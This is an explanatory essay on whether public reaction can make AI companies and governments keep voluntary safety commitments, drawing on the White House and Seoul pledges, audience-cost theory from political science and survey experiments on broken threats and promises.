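# Can the public hold AI companies and governments to their safety commitments?

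## What has been promised, and what holding someone to it requires

Since 2023, many governments and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made a long series of public promises about safety. Companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft and, in the extreme case, to abandon a model whose risks they cannot control. Governments have promised their voters new laws and have promised one another common methods of testing. Most of these promises have no legal force, so a company that breaks one will usually face no fine. Any outside pressure on a company to keep its word is likely to come from customers who may leave, staff who may resign and investors who may sell, while a government has to worry about its voters.

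### What counts as a commitment

A safety commitment is a public statement by a company or government that it will, or will not, do something to reduce risks from AI. It differs from a law in that the promiser chooses it and no legislature has attached a penalty to it. Parties to a contract can go to court if the other side defaults, but a company that posts a promise on its website has normally signed nothing with its readers. A commitment also differs from a forecast. A company that predicts its next model will be unable to help anyone build a biological weapon is mistaken if the model can, but it has broken a commitment only if it promised to check and didn't.

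Statements of values are harder to classify. In December 2026 King Charles presented a set of principles for AI. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop them, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Under one principle, quoted in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is hard to think of an act that would plainly contradict this, so it remains an aspiration until somebody turns it into a statement about what a particular company will do.

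A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment in force at the time. A company that openly rewrites a promise and then follows the new version has not breached the old one, though people may well resent the change.

### What accountability is

Holding someone to a promise takes more than disapproval. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but Bovens includes consequences because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes giving an account from merely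 providing information.

He counts bad publicity as a consequence, as well as formal penalties such as fines. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism and corruption. The forum that exposes misconduct also doesn't have to be the one that punishes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce anything and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. The obligation to explain can even be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. So a promise without legal force can, in principle, give rise to accountability in the full sense.

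The general public is an awkward forum, though, because customers and voters cannot summon a chief executive and ask follow-up questions. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because open information does not guarantee that any specific forum will scrutinise it. Publishing a safety report informs the public, but the company does not answer to the public unless a journalist, a legislator or an outside assessor questions it for them.

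### The main promises

The first large set of company promises came out of negotiations with the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen companies that signed in three waves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

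The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. The companies undertake to:

1. have people inside and outside the company "red-team" their models, that is, deliberately try to make them misbehave;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model);
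4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images came from an AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

The last of these has little to do with restraint. The red-teaming promise is the most detailed. It covers all major public releases of new models within scope. Where relevant, testers are to give significant attention to whether a model makes weapons easier to build, helps find and exploit software flaws, or can copy itself.

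The phrase "within scope" narrows the commitments considerably. In the July 2023 version, Wang and colleagues note, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company trailing the leaders could release a new model that none of those promises covered. The September version covers models more powerful than the company's own best, which brings in the trailing companies but still leaves out any new model even slightly less powerful than its maker's best. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the commitments. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor them either, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main flaw in the design. In September 2026 six companies signed another White House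 accord, on audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this accord as self-regulation too.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen companies. Nine of them had also signed at the White House, would soon do so, or shared a parent group with a company that did. The list also includes companies outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China.

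The nine companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all had signed the White House text by September 2023.

The Seoul commitments added a stopping rule. Each company promises to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot keep risks below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". They can also change their approach without breaking the commitments, but only if they publish the change and their reasons.

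The text also has a heading on accountability, under which the companies promise to review their internal governance and assign roles and resources. In Bovens's terms, this makes staff answer to the company. As for outsiders, the companies promise only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in checking them.

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy setting out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, and which safeguards it will tighten when a model comes too close to one. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies by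 an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that they contained a clause much like the Seoul stopping rule, under which the developer halts development and deployment if its safeguards are insufficient. All three developers also expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but did not promise it. A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone else's agreement, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies as a weakness of voluntary commitments in general.

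The British Labour Party published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, three weeks before it won a general election. Computer Weekly quotes its pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* records that no such bill had appeared more than two years and one change of prime minister later. The pledge had no deadline, so ministers could still describe it as pending.

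Governments' promises to one another are mostly declarations. The newest is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose supporters commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

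### From a promise to a deterrent

For fear of the public to keep any of these promises alive, four things have to happen:

1. The promiser makes a promise that its later conduct could contradict.
2. If it breaks the promise, somebody notices and tells others.
3. An audience, meaning the people with the power to hurt the promiser, punishes it for the breach.
4. The promiser foresees the punishment while it is still deciding what to do, and keeps the promise to avoid it.

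Suppose a company promises to let an outside institute test its next model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to hold back the release until the institute has reported. The tests need six weeks. In the second week a rival launches a competing model, and the managers consider releasing theirs at once. They expect that if they did, the institute would announce that it had not finished, newspapers would report this, and several banks would cancel their contracts. So they wait. The prospect of these consequences was enough to deter them, and nobody had to punish the company.

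If the company has instead promised only "appropriate testing", its managers can run an afternoon of checks in-house and release the model. Critics may call this reckless, but they will struggle to show that the company broke its promise, and the banks will have no breach to react to.

Another option is to keep the strict wording and bind the institute to confidentiality. Customers cannot tell from using a model whether it was tested, so managers can skip the tests at little risk. A failure to publish a safety framework is much easier to spot, because anyone can check the company's website. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had by then joined the Seoul commitments had not published one. But missing evidence does not prove a breach. As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House signatories never promised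 to publish most of what they do, so a company may be keeping its commitments without showing it publicly.

Companies can go unpunished even when the facts are public. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, the ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Those agreements were also voluntary. Officials may have pressed the companies in private, and late access is not the same as refused access. Still, the ministry's answer gave developers little reason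 to expect public consequences for delay.

The remaining question is whether the managers expect to suffer for breaking the promise. They may wrongly believe that nobody will find out, or the person who decides on the release may expect to leave the company before the banks withdraw. The company then suffers the loss, but it has already released the model untested. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the general point that accountability basically takes place after the fact, even if policy-makers anticipate it. This is a serious limitation for a promise about severe risks, because customers who leave after a disaster have not prevented it. Nearly all the protective value of their anger therefore depends on managers expecting it.

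A little arithmetic shows how the steps depend on one another. Let *p* be the managers' estimate of the chance that outsiders notice a breach, *q* their estimate of the chance that an audience then punishes it, *L* the loss if it does, and *G* the gain from releasing early. If only money matters to them, they keep the promise when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model early is worth $100 million to a company, and that punishment for breaking its commitment would cost it $300 million. If detection and punishment are both certain, the company waits. If each has a 50% chance, the expected loss is only $75 million, and the company releases the model. If the commitment is worded so loosely that nothing could breach it, the chance of detecting a breach is zero, and no penalty, however large, will deter the company.

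A company may still run its tests when the chain fails, because a dangerous product is bad for business or because its staff think testing is right. So when a company keeps a promise, that does not prove fear of the public made it do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behaviour.

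## The theory of audience costs and how it carries over to safety promises

For more than thirty years, political scientists have studied how leaders are punished for breaking their word, mostly in the case of presidents and prime ministers who threaten war. An audience cost is the loss someone suffers from their own audience for publicly saying one thing and doing another. Fearon (1994) developed the standard model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* to explain how a government that is willing to fight can convince an opponent of this when a bluffing government would say the same thing.

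### Fearon's crisis game

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models two states that dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory, in front of their own citizens. At every moment, each state can attack, back down or escalate, which here just means letting the confrontation continue. If either state attacks, both suffer a loss from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost. This cost starts at zero and rises with the length of the crisis, at a rate that depends on how sensitive the state's audience is.

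For example, suppose two states, North and South, would each lose 60 in a war. North's audience cost rises by 6 a day and South's by 3. Suppose also, for now, that everyone knows these figures. On day 10 North would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on it would rather fight. South reaches the same point only on day 20. So if the crisis lasts until day 10, South faces an opponent that will never give in, and South would back down, losing 30 rather than the 60 it would lose in a war. But if South is going to back down on day 10 anyway, it does better to back down on day 0, when it would lose nothing. North has no reason to give up earlier, since it only needs to last until day 10. South therefore concedes at once, and neither leader incurs any audience cost.

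In Fearon's full model, each state knows how much a war would harm it but has only a rough idea of how much it would harm the other. A state that war would ruin therefore has a reason to pretend it would fight. The longer a state escalates, the more it loses by backing down, so reluctant states drop out along the way, and those that remain are increasingly likely to follow through on their threats.

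By the same reasoning, threats are more informative when they come from the side with the more sensitive audience. If North bluffs for five days and then retreats, it loses 30, while South would lose 15 for the same bluff. A leader of North who doesn't want a war is therefore less likely to bluff, and an opponent has more reason to believe North's threats. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that publicly known military strength has no direct effect on who gives way once a crisis has begun. He also infers that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, a claim that later researchers have disputed.

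The mechanism carries an inherent risk. Slantchev (2006) points out in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* that if two leaders both escalate too far, each can reach the point where backing down would be worse for them than war, and then neither will back down.

A harsher audience does not always help a state, either. Özyurt keeps the structure of the game but lets each state suspect from the start that the other is stubborn, meaning that it will never give up, whatever the prize or the cost of war. A leader might, for example, be convinced that parliament would never ratify a concession. A state that is only pretending to be stubborn will keep waiting only if the other side is likely enough to give up. North has the harsher audience and loses more by waiting, so South has to give up at a higher rate to make waiting worthwhile for North. (With a prize worth 100, the initial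 rates are 6% a day for South and 3% for North.) Each day that South does not give up is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness than a day on which North does not, and South builds a reputation for stubbornness faster.

This reputation gives South the advantage when the odds that a state is stubborn exceed the ratio of the prize to the cost of war. With a prize of 100 and a war cost of 60, each side would have to think the other more than 62.5% likely to be stubborn. With a prize of 20 and the same war cost, the threshold falls to 25%. So the state with the most to fear from its public is not always in the strongest position.

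### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make an intention believable. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they incur only if they fail to follow through, as with a public threat that voters will remember. They sink costs when they incur them up front, whatever they do later. Mobilising troops is his example of a sunk cost, because the government has spent the money whether or not it fights.

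A company that publicly promises not to release a model whose risks it cannot keep below a stated threshold is trying to tie its hands. The promise hurts the company only if it releases such a model and people find out. If the same company spends $50 million protecting its model weights before it has a model worth stealing, it sinks a cost. Outsiders may reasonably conclude that it takes theft seriously, since a company that didn't care would have kept the money. But the spending doesn't increase the penalty for behaving recklessly next year. A very rich company might also spend $50 million just to look responsible, in which case outsiders learn little.

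Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes commitment from signalling. A signal reveals what somebody already intends to do, while a commitment changes their later incentives. Signals from AI companies are of some use to the public, but a company's intentions can change when a competitor gets ahead, and a promise will survive that only if it works as a commitment.

Some acts both sink costs and tie hands. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) notes that mobilisation costs money whatever the outcome and also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. He finds that this makes bluffing possible, whereas nobody bluffs in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. An AI company that builds a large testing laboratory does something similar. The money is spent, but the next round of tests will be quicker and cheaper,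 so the company gains less by skipping it.

### Why an audience would punish a broken promise

In his 1994 article, Fearon mostly assumes that the audience will impose costs on a leader who breaks their word. According to Slantchev, he justifies this by appealing to national honour, saying that citizens punish a leader who fails to uphold it. On this view, breaking one's word violates a norm, and citizens punish the violation without any further calculation.

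Slantchev reports two objections that critics have raised to the idea that citizens would resent a leader for a failed bluff. Bluffing may have been the best strategy available, and citizens may be glad that the leader stayed out of a costly war. Both objections have less force against safety promises. A bluff is meant to deceive a foreign adversary, and citizens have not usually relied on it. But people may well rely on a company's statement that it tests its models, and if the statement was false, the company has misled them. The norm against breaking one's word to people who trusted it is much more familiar than any norm against unsuccessful bluffing.

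A second explanation is that backing down suggests incompetence. In Smith's *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (1998), a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, and voters use the outcome to judge that ability. Competent leaders expect to do well if they carry out their threats, so voters infer that a leader who backs down is incompetent and have a reason to replace them. Similarly, a customer might think that a well-run AI company would have left enough time for the tests it promised, and that one that skipped them is probably careless elsewhere. But an investor may take the same breach as proof that the managers know how to move fast.

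Slantchev objects that no leader is ever punished in Smith's model. Leaders who expect to back down never make a threat, so voters never see a broken one, and Smith has to assume what voters would conclude if they did. The criticism seems fair. It also complicates the search for evidence, because a public that deters perfectly would leave no punishments to observe. If few companies have been punished, the public may be powerless, or companies that expected to break a promise may never have made it. Clear, well-known breaches that nobody punished would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

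The remaining explanation is about honesty. Özyurt credits Guisinger and Smith, among others, with the idea that a leader's rhetoric loses credibility when he backs down. Being believed is useful, so a leader with an unspoilt record has a reason to protect it. An AI company benefits from being believed in much the same way, for instance when a government is deciding whether to legislate or a hospital whether to hand over patient data.

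How an audience should respond then depends on whether the bad record belongs to the chief executive or the company. If people distrust the chief executive personally, the board can restore the company's credibility by replacing him. Replacing him changes little if they distrust the company itself, and customers who need a supplier they can trust will go elsewhere.

These explanations can all be true at once, but audiences don't seem to give them equal weight. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post by one of the researchers involved, reports that domestic audiences care more about a leader's perceived competence than about how the leader manages the nation's reputation. If the same holds for AI companies, accusing one of breaking its word may carry less weight with the public than accusing it of incompetence.

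### Is it rational to punish once the deed is done?

The public may not punish broken promises, even if it would be better off being known to do so. Fearon defended his assumption by arguing that citizens, if they could write a "wage contract" for their leader, would want it to penalise escalating and then backing down. Slantchev replies that "wishing a commitment does not make it credible". Citizens must still have a reason to carry out the punishment once the leader has backed down. Without one, the threat of punishment is no more believable than a leader's promise to resign after backing down.

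Slantchev looks for such a reason in what economists call moral hazard, which arises when one party acts for another, the two want different things, and the party being represented cannot directly observe what the other has done. If the leader and citizens want the same things, he will do what they would have done in his place, and they will have nothing to punish. If he cares more about the dispute than they do, they will be relieved when he retreats. Their threat to punish him for backing down is credible only if they mind the retreat more than he does, which Slantchev calls a heroic assumption in foreign policy. During crises, the public opposes escalation more often than it demands it. He suggests that domestic opposition to invading Iraq gave Saddam Hussein reason to doubt American threats.

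The conflict of interest is easier to identify with AI. A company keeps much of the profit from an early release, while people who have never used its products bear part of the risk. Self-interest alone can therefore make the public care more than the company's managers do about whether the safety tests took place.

But a customer can care about a breach and still have no reason to act on it. Cancelling her subscription won't recall a model that is already out. It might help deter the next breach, but one customer among millions makes almost no difference. She would also lose a product she likes, and if every customer reasons this way, nobody leaves.

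Audience costs have a rational basis if a broken promise is evidence of how the company will behave in future. If a bank's supplier promises to test its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and then does not, the bank has grounds to doubt the supplier's other assurances, including those about the bank's own data. The bank can leave purely to protect itself, and its departure also punishes the supplier. Perversely, this means that the companies with the best reputations have the most to lose, because people who already thought a company was unreliable learn nothing new from another broken promise and have no new reason to leave.

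In Slantchev's theory, citizens excuse honest mistakes but punish a leader for doing something they would not have wanted if they had known what he knew. By that standard, a company that released a defensive tool before finishing its tests, because an attack was already under way, might deserve to escape punishment even though it broke its promise.

The audience has to find out what the promiser knew, which is difficult. Slantchev shows that citizens who hear only from the government and the opposition will generally not learn enough to make punishment credible, in democracies or in autocracies, because both sides have political reasons to distort the truth. An independent press can change this even if its reports are imprecise and somewhat biased, as long as politicians cannot easily manipulate it. Statements from an AI company and its competitors present the same difficulty, because each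 can gain from what the public believes.

### A condition for a self-enforcing promise

A promise is self-enforcing if, without a court intervening, the promiser does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *G* expressed this condition for an audience that never accuses a promiser who has kept the promise. For audiences that sometimes do, two probabilities replace *p*. The chance that the audience judges the promise broken is *d*₁ if the promiser has broken it and *d*₀ if the promiser has kept it. *s* replaces *q* as the chance that the audience then acts, *C* replaces *L* as the promiser's loss if the audience acts, and *B* replaces *G* as the promiser's gain from breaking the promise.

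A promiser that breaks its word can expect *B* − *d*₁ × *s* × *C*. One that keeps it can expect −*d*₀ × *s* × *C*, because it may still suffer from a false accusation. Keeping the promise is better when

(*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *s* × *C* > *B*.

Unlike Fearon's model, this teaching device has no opponent or escalation, and nobody in it learns about anyone's resolve.

Suppose that *B* = 100, *C* = 1,000 and *s* = 0.5, and that the audience never wrongly condemns a promiser who has kept its word, so that *d*₀ = 0. The condition becomes *d*₁ × 500 > 100, and *d*₁ must exceed 0.2. In other words, the promise holds if the audience would recognise slightly more than one breach in five. This is fairly encouraging, since it means that outsiders can miss most breaches and still deter them, as long as the punishment is large compared with the gain. (False accusations make the condition harder to meet, and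 they are a serious problem when the evidence is technical.)

This encouraging result depends on the other numbers, however. If a competitor's launch raises the gain from an early release to 250, *d*₁ has to exceed 0.5 for keeping the promise to be the better choice. At 500, the gain equals the whole expected punishment, so even an audience that recognises every breach is not enough. The same happens at the original gain of 100 if the audience becomes apathetic and *s* falls to 0.1, so better monitoring cannot make up for an audience that is unwilling to act.

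The condition also shows why sunk costs alone cannot make a company keep its promise. If the company has already spent 50 on a testing laboratory, that money is gone whether it keeps the promise or breaks it, so the 50 cancels out. The laboratory helps only if it changes another term. For example, if it speeds up the tests enough that skipping them gains the company 60 instead of 100, the required *d*₁ falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

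The condition leaves out the choice of whether to promise at all. The audience may treat a company that broke its promise worse than one that kept it, which deters breaches. But it may also treat the promise-breaker worse than a company that never promised anything, which gives a cautious company a reason not to promise. Governments face the same choice. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s and argues that states and leaders tend to avoid it because they want to stay flexible. Özyurt gives the example of the first President Bush, who threatened Iraq explicitly over Kuwait in 1990 but kept his policy on Bosnia vague.

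### Where the analogy strains

In Fearon's model, leaders make a threat during a crisis and must either carry it out or publicly back down within days or weeks. A safety promise may stand for years before anything tests it, and by then the people who made it may have left. Audience costs in the model rise with time because the confrontation continues in public, whereas attention to a document on a company's website is more likely to fade. Military alliances may be a better comparison, since they also involve promises that stand for years. According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, researchers have found that countries that uphold their alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms. This modestly supports the idea that a record of keeping standing promises brings benefits, although allied governments have far more reason to study each other's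 records than most customers have to study a software supplier's.

Safety commitments also differ from threats in that they promise restraint rather than force. A leader whose threat works never has to carry it out, but a company has to keep its promise with every model, accepting delays or losing features each time. The benefits, such as customers' trust or a government's decision not to legislate, may arrive soon after the promise is made. This tempts the company to collect the benefits first and drop the restraint later, a temptation Fearon's leader doesn't have. A broken safety commitment is also harder to see, because few outsiders notice a skipped test, while everyone notices when an army that was supposed to march stays at home.

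A firm also faces a more divided audience than a political leader does. Slantchev treats removal from office as the only sanction a domestic audience has, and all citizens share the same leader. An AI company isn't elected, and its customers, staff and investors can each hurt it in different ways and may want opposite things. If customers leave over a breach while investors welcome the early release, the loss *C* in the condition is the harm from losing customers minus the benefit from pleasing investors.

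Competition probably weakens the analogy most. In Fearon's game, a state that stands by its threat gains at its rival's expense, whereas an AI company that keeps a promise to delay a release may lose customers to its rivals. The company's gain from breaking the promise therefore depends on what other companies do, and can rise suddenly even if its own plans have not changed. Customers may also sympathise with a company that they think had to keep up with less scrupulous competitors, and be slower to punish it, so a rival's action can raise *B* and lower *s* at the same time.

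Finally, the crisis game assumes that the audience has heard the threat. Leaders make threats on television, while companies often put safety commitments in long policy documents that few customers read. Someone who doesn't know about a promise can't tell that a company has broken it, however much she knows about the company's conduct. Suppose the audience has a 0.4 chance of knowing about the promise and an independent 0.4 chance of learning what the company did. Then *d*₁ is only 0.16, and with the figures used above the company breaks its promise. Raising either chance to 0.6 brings *d*₁ to 0.24, which is enough to make the company keep its promise. Publicizing a promise can therefore do as much to make a company keep it as monitoring the company more closely.

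## What experiments and history say about audience costs

Political scientists have looked for audience costs in opinion surveys and in the records of real crises. Survey respondents fairly reliably give a lower rating to a president who makes a threat and doesn't carry it out, but scholars who study real crises have trouble finding leaders whose own public punished them for backing down. Both kinds of evidence concern military disputes, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy.

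### The basic experiment

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reported the first direct evidence of audience costs. Its survey described a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some respondents read that the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did not. Respondents were assigned to a version at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and both were judging the same outcome because the United States stayed out in both versions. Support for the president was 16 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat.

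Tomz also varied the invader's motive, power and form of government, and the American interests at stake. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions, and was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, note that 72% of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61% when those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded.

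A penalty can be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. If a president expects to lose 16 approval points by backing down and 25 by fighting, the threat is still a bluff. Trager and Vavreck ran two experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

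### Breaking a promise of restraint

Levy and colleagues tested a leader's promise not to act, the nearest military equivalent to a safety commitment. They open with Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states and within months was planning an attack in Virginia. They reasoned that if people dislike inconsistency itself, the public should punish a leader who "backs into" a war after promising to stay out, as well as one who backs out of a threat.

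In the summer of 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and divided them at random into six groups of about 370. Everyone read an invasion scenario much like Tomz's. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or didn't. In two groups, the president also had new information that justified the change of course, and military experts agreed with it. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and did not say how any war turned out.

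| What the president said | What the president did | New information? | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

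Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action after saying different things. Presidents who stayed out lost 22 points if they had threatened to fight, while those who sent troops lost 12 points if they had promised to stay out, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 19 points. Respondents therefore punished a broken promise of restraint, but only about half as much as a broken threat.

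The researchers suggest the difference may have arisen because the threat specified what would trigger it, which made a failure to act easy to recognise. Respondents may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", and they were 8 points more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who went in had learned something new. These explanations are tentative, but the one about triggers gives some hope for safety commitments. A promise to withhold any model that crosses a stated threshold also specifies its trigger, so breaking it might look more like failing to carry out a threat.

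In follow-up questions, backing out of a threat made respondents over 30 percentage points more likely to call the president incompetent, while going to war after promising to stay out added only 8 points. Yet both made respondents over 30 points more likely to say that other countries would doubt future American threats and promises. If the same pattern holds for AI, a company could release a model it had promised to hold back, lose much of its credibility on safety, and still look competent to its customers.

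This result comes from one unrepresentative sample. Of the respondents, 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, and they were more often male and university-educated, although the results were similar across the subgroups the researchers checked. More troubling is a later attempt to repeat the experiment, reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Using data from July and August 2021, it again finds a penalty for backing out but none for backing in, and it suggests that the penalty may depend on the period or the context. The evidence from the closest experimental match to a broken safety promise therefore consists of one positive result and one failure to reproduce it, so it would be unwise to count on the full 12 points.

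### Is it the broken word or the policy?

Someone who opposes foreign wars may dislike a threat whatever the president does afterwards. Tomz's comparison cannot separate this dislike from disapproval of breaking a promise, because the president who stayed out never made a threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated them by adding a president who threatened and then fought. The difference in approval between this president and the one who stayed out measures what they call belligerence costs. The difference between this president and one who made the same threat but backed down measures inconsistency costs.

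Kertzer and Brutger's American respondents rated a leader who made an empty threat 1.36 points lower on a seven-point approval scale than one who stayed out. Belligerence accounted for 0.56 points of that drop and inconsistency for 0.80, or about three-fifths. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeats the test in seven democracies, with about 2,000 respondents for each comparison in each country. Negative numbers in the table mean lower approval.

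| Country | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

Inconsistency lowered approval everywhere. Attitudes to belligerence varied so much that the average is indistinguishable from zero, and in the United States they had reversed since the original study. The researchers suspect that American involvement in the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular, but they stress that this is a guess. The combined penalty is 0.66 points, about half the size of the original one. This is a moderate effect, about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are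 spread).

The inconsistency column compares a president who fought with one who didn't, so it reflects whether respondents wanted to fight as well as how much they disliked inconsistency. Nigerians were the keenest on intervention and punished backing down most, while Israelis were the least keen and punished it least. Within the samples, more hawkish respondents, meaning those readier to support military force, also punished inconsistency more. The estimates imply a penalty of about 0.4 points among respondents at the dovish end of the 1-to-5 hawkishness scale and 1.35 points among those at the hawkish end.

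But policy preferences can't explain the whole penalty. By the same estimates, the most dovish respondents rated a president who threatened and fought almost half a point lower than one who stayed out. Once the president had made the threat, however, they rated backing down about 0.4 points lower than fighting a war they hadn't wanted. It is hard to see why they would do this unless they minded the broken word or what it suggested about the president. (The figures come from a straight line fitted to everyone's answers, so they are rough at the ends of the scale.)

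This problem affects Levy and colleagues' data less, because their respondents liked fighting and staying out about equally, at 53% and 51%. Comparing the president who broke the promise to stay out with the one who kept it gives a penalty of 10 points instead of 12. With a real safety promise, people may like one outcome more than the other. If customers are eager for a new model, their pleasure at getting it may offset much of their disapproval of a company that releases it before finishing the promised tests.

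### Excuses and party loyalty

In Levy and colleagues' survey, the new information raised approval of the president who backed out of a threat from 29% to 65%, above the 51% for a president who had never made a threat. It raised approval of the president who broke the promise to stay out from 41% to 51%. That left a gap of 2 points with the president who had threatened and fought, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

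Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), whose wording Levy and colleagues borrowed, found something similar. In their survey, 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who made a threat but backed down after learning something new. The difference was not statistically significant, but the usual penalty for an empty threat had disappeared. Respondents seem to have taken the change of course as a sign of good judgement.

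This is reasonable, because a company that discovers a promised test measures the wrong thing may do better to drop the test than to run it for consistency. But these surveys presented the new information as a fact. A follow-up by Levy and colleagues found that either the information or the experts' agreement was enough to reduce the penalty, with the information having a slightly larger effect. A real president's opponents would probably dispute both the information and the agreement, and a company's critics might call its reason a pretext. Still, most customers cannot check a technical excuse, and some will give the company the benefit of the doubt.

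In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) compared Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president. Respondents from both parties punished all three for backing down, so partisanship evidently did not cancel the penalty. The president could again reduce it by saying that backing down served the national interest. An AI company could argue similarly that a delay would give a foreign rival the lead.

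### The historical case against audience costs

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) looked for the same reactions in real crises and found few. Leaders seldom made the clear threats the theory requires. They stayed flexible about when, where and how they would act, and about what would provoke them. Snyder and Borghard also argued that publics care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

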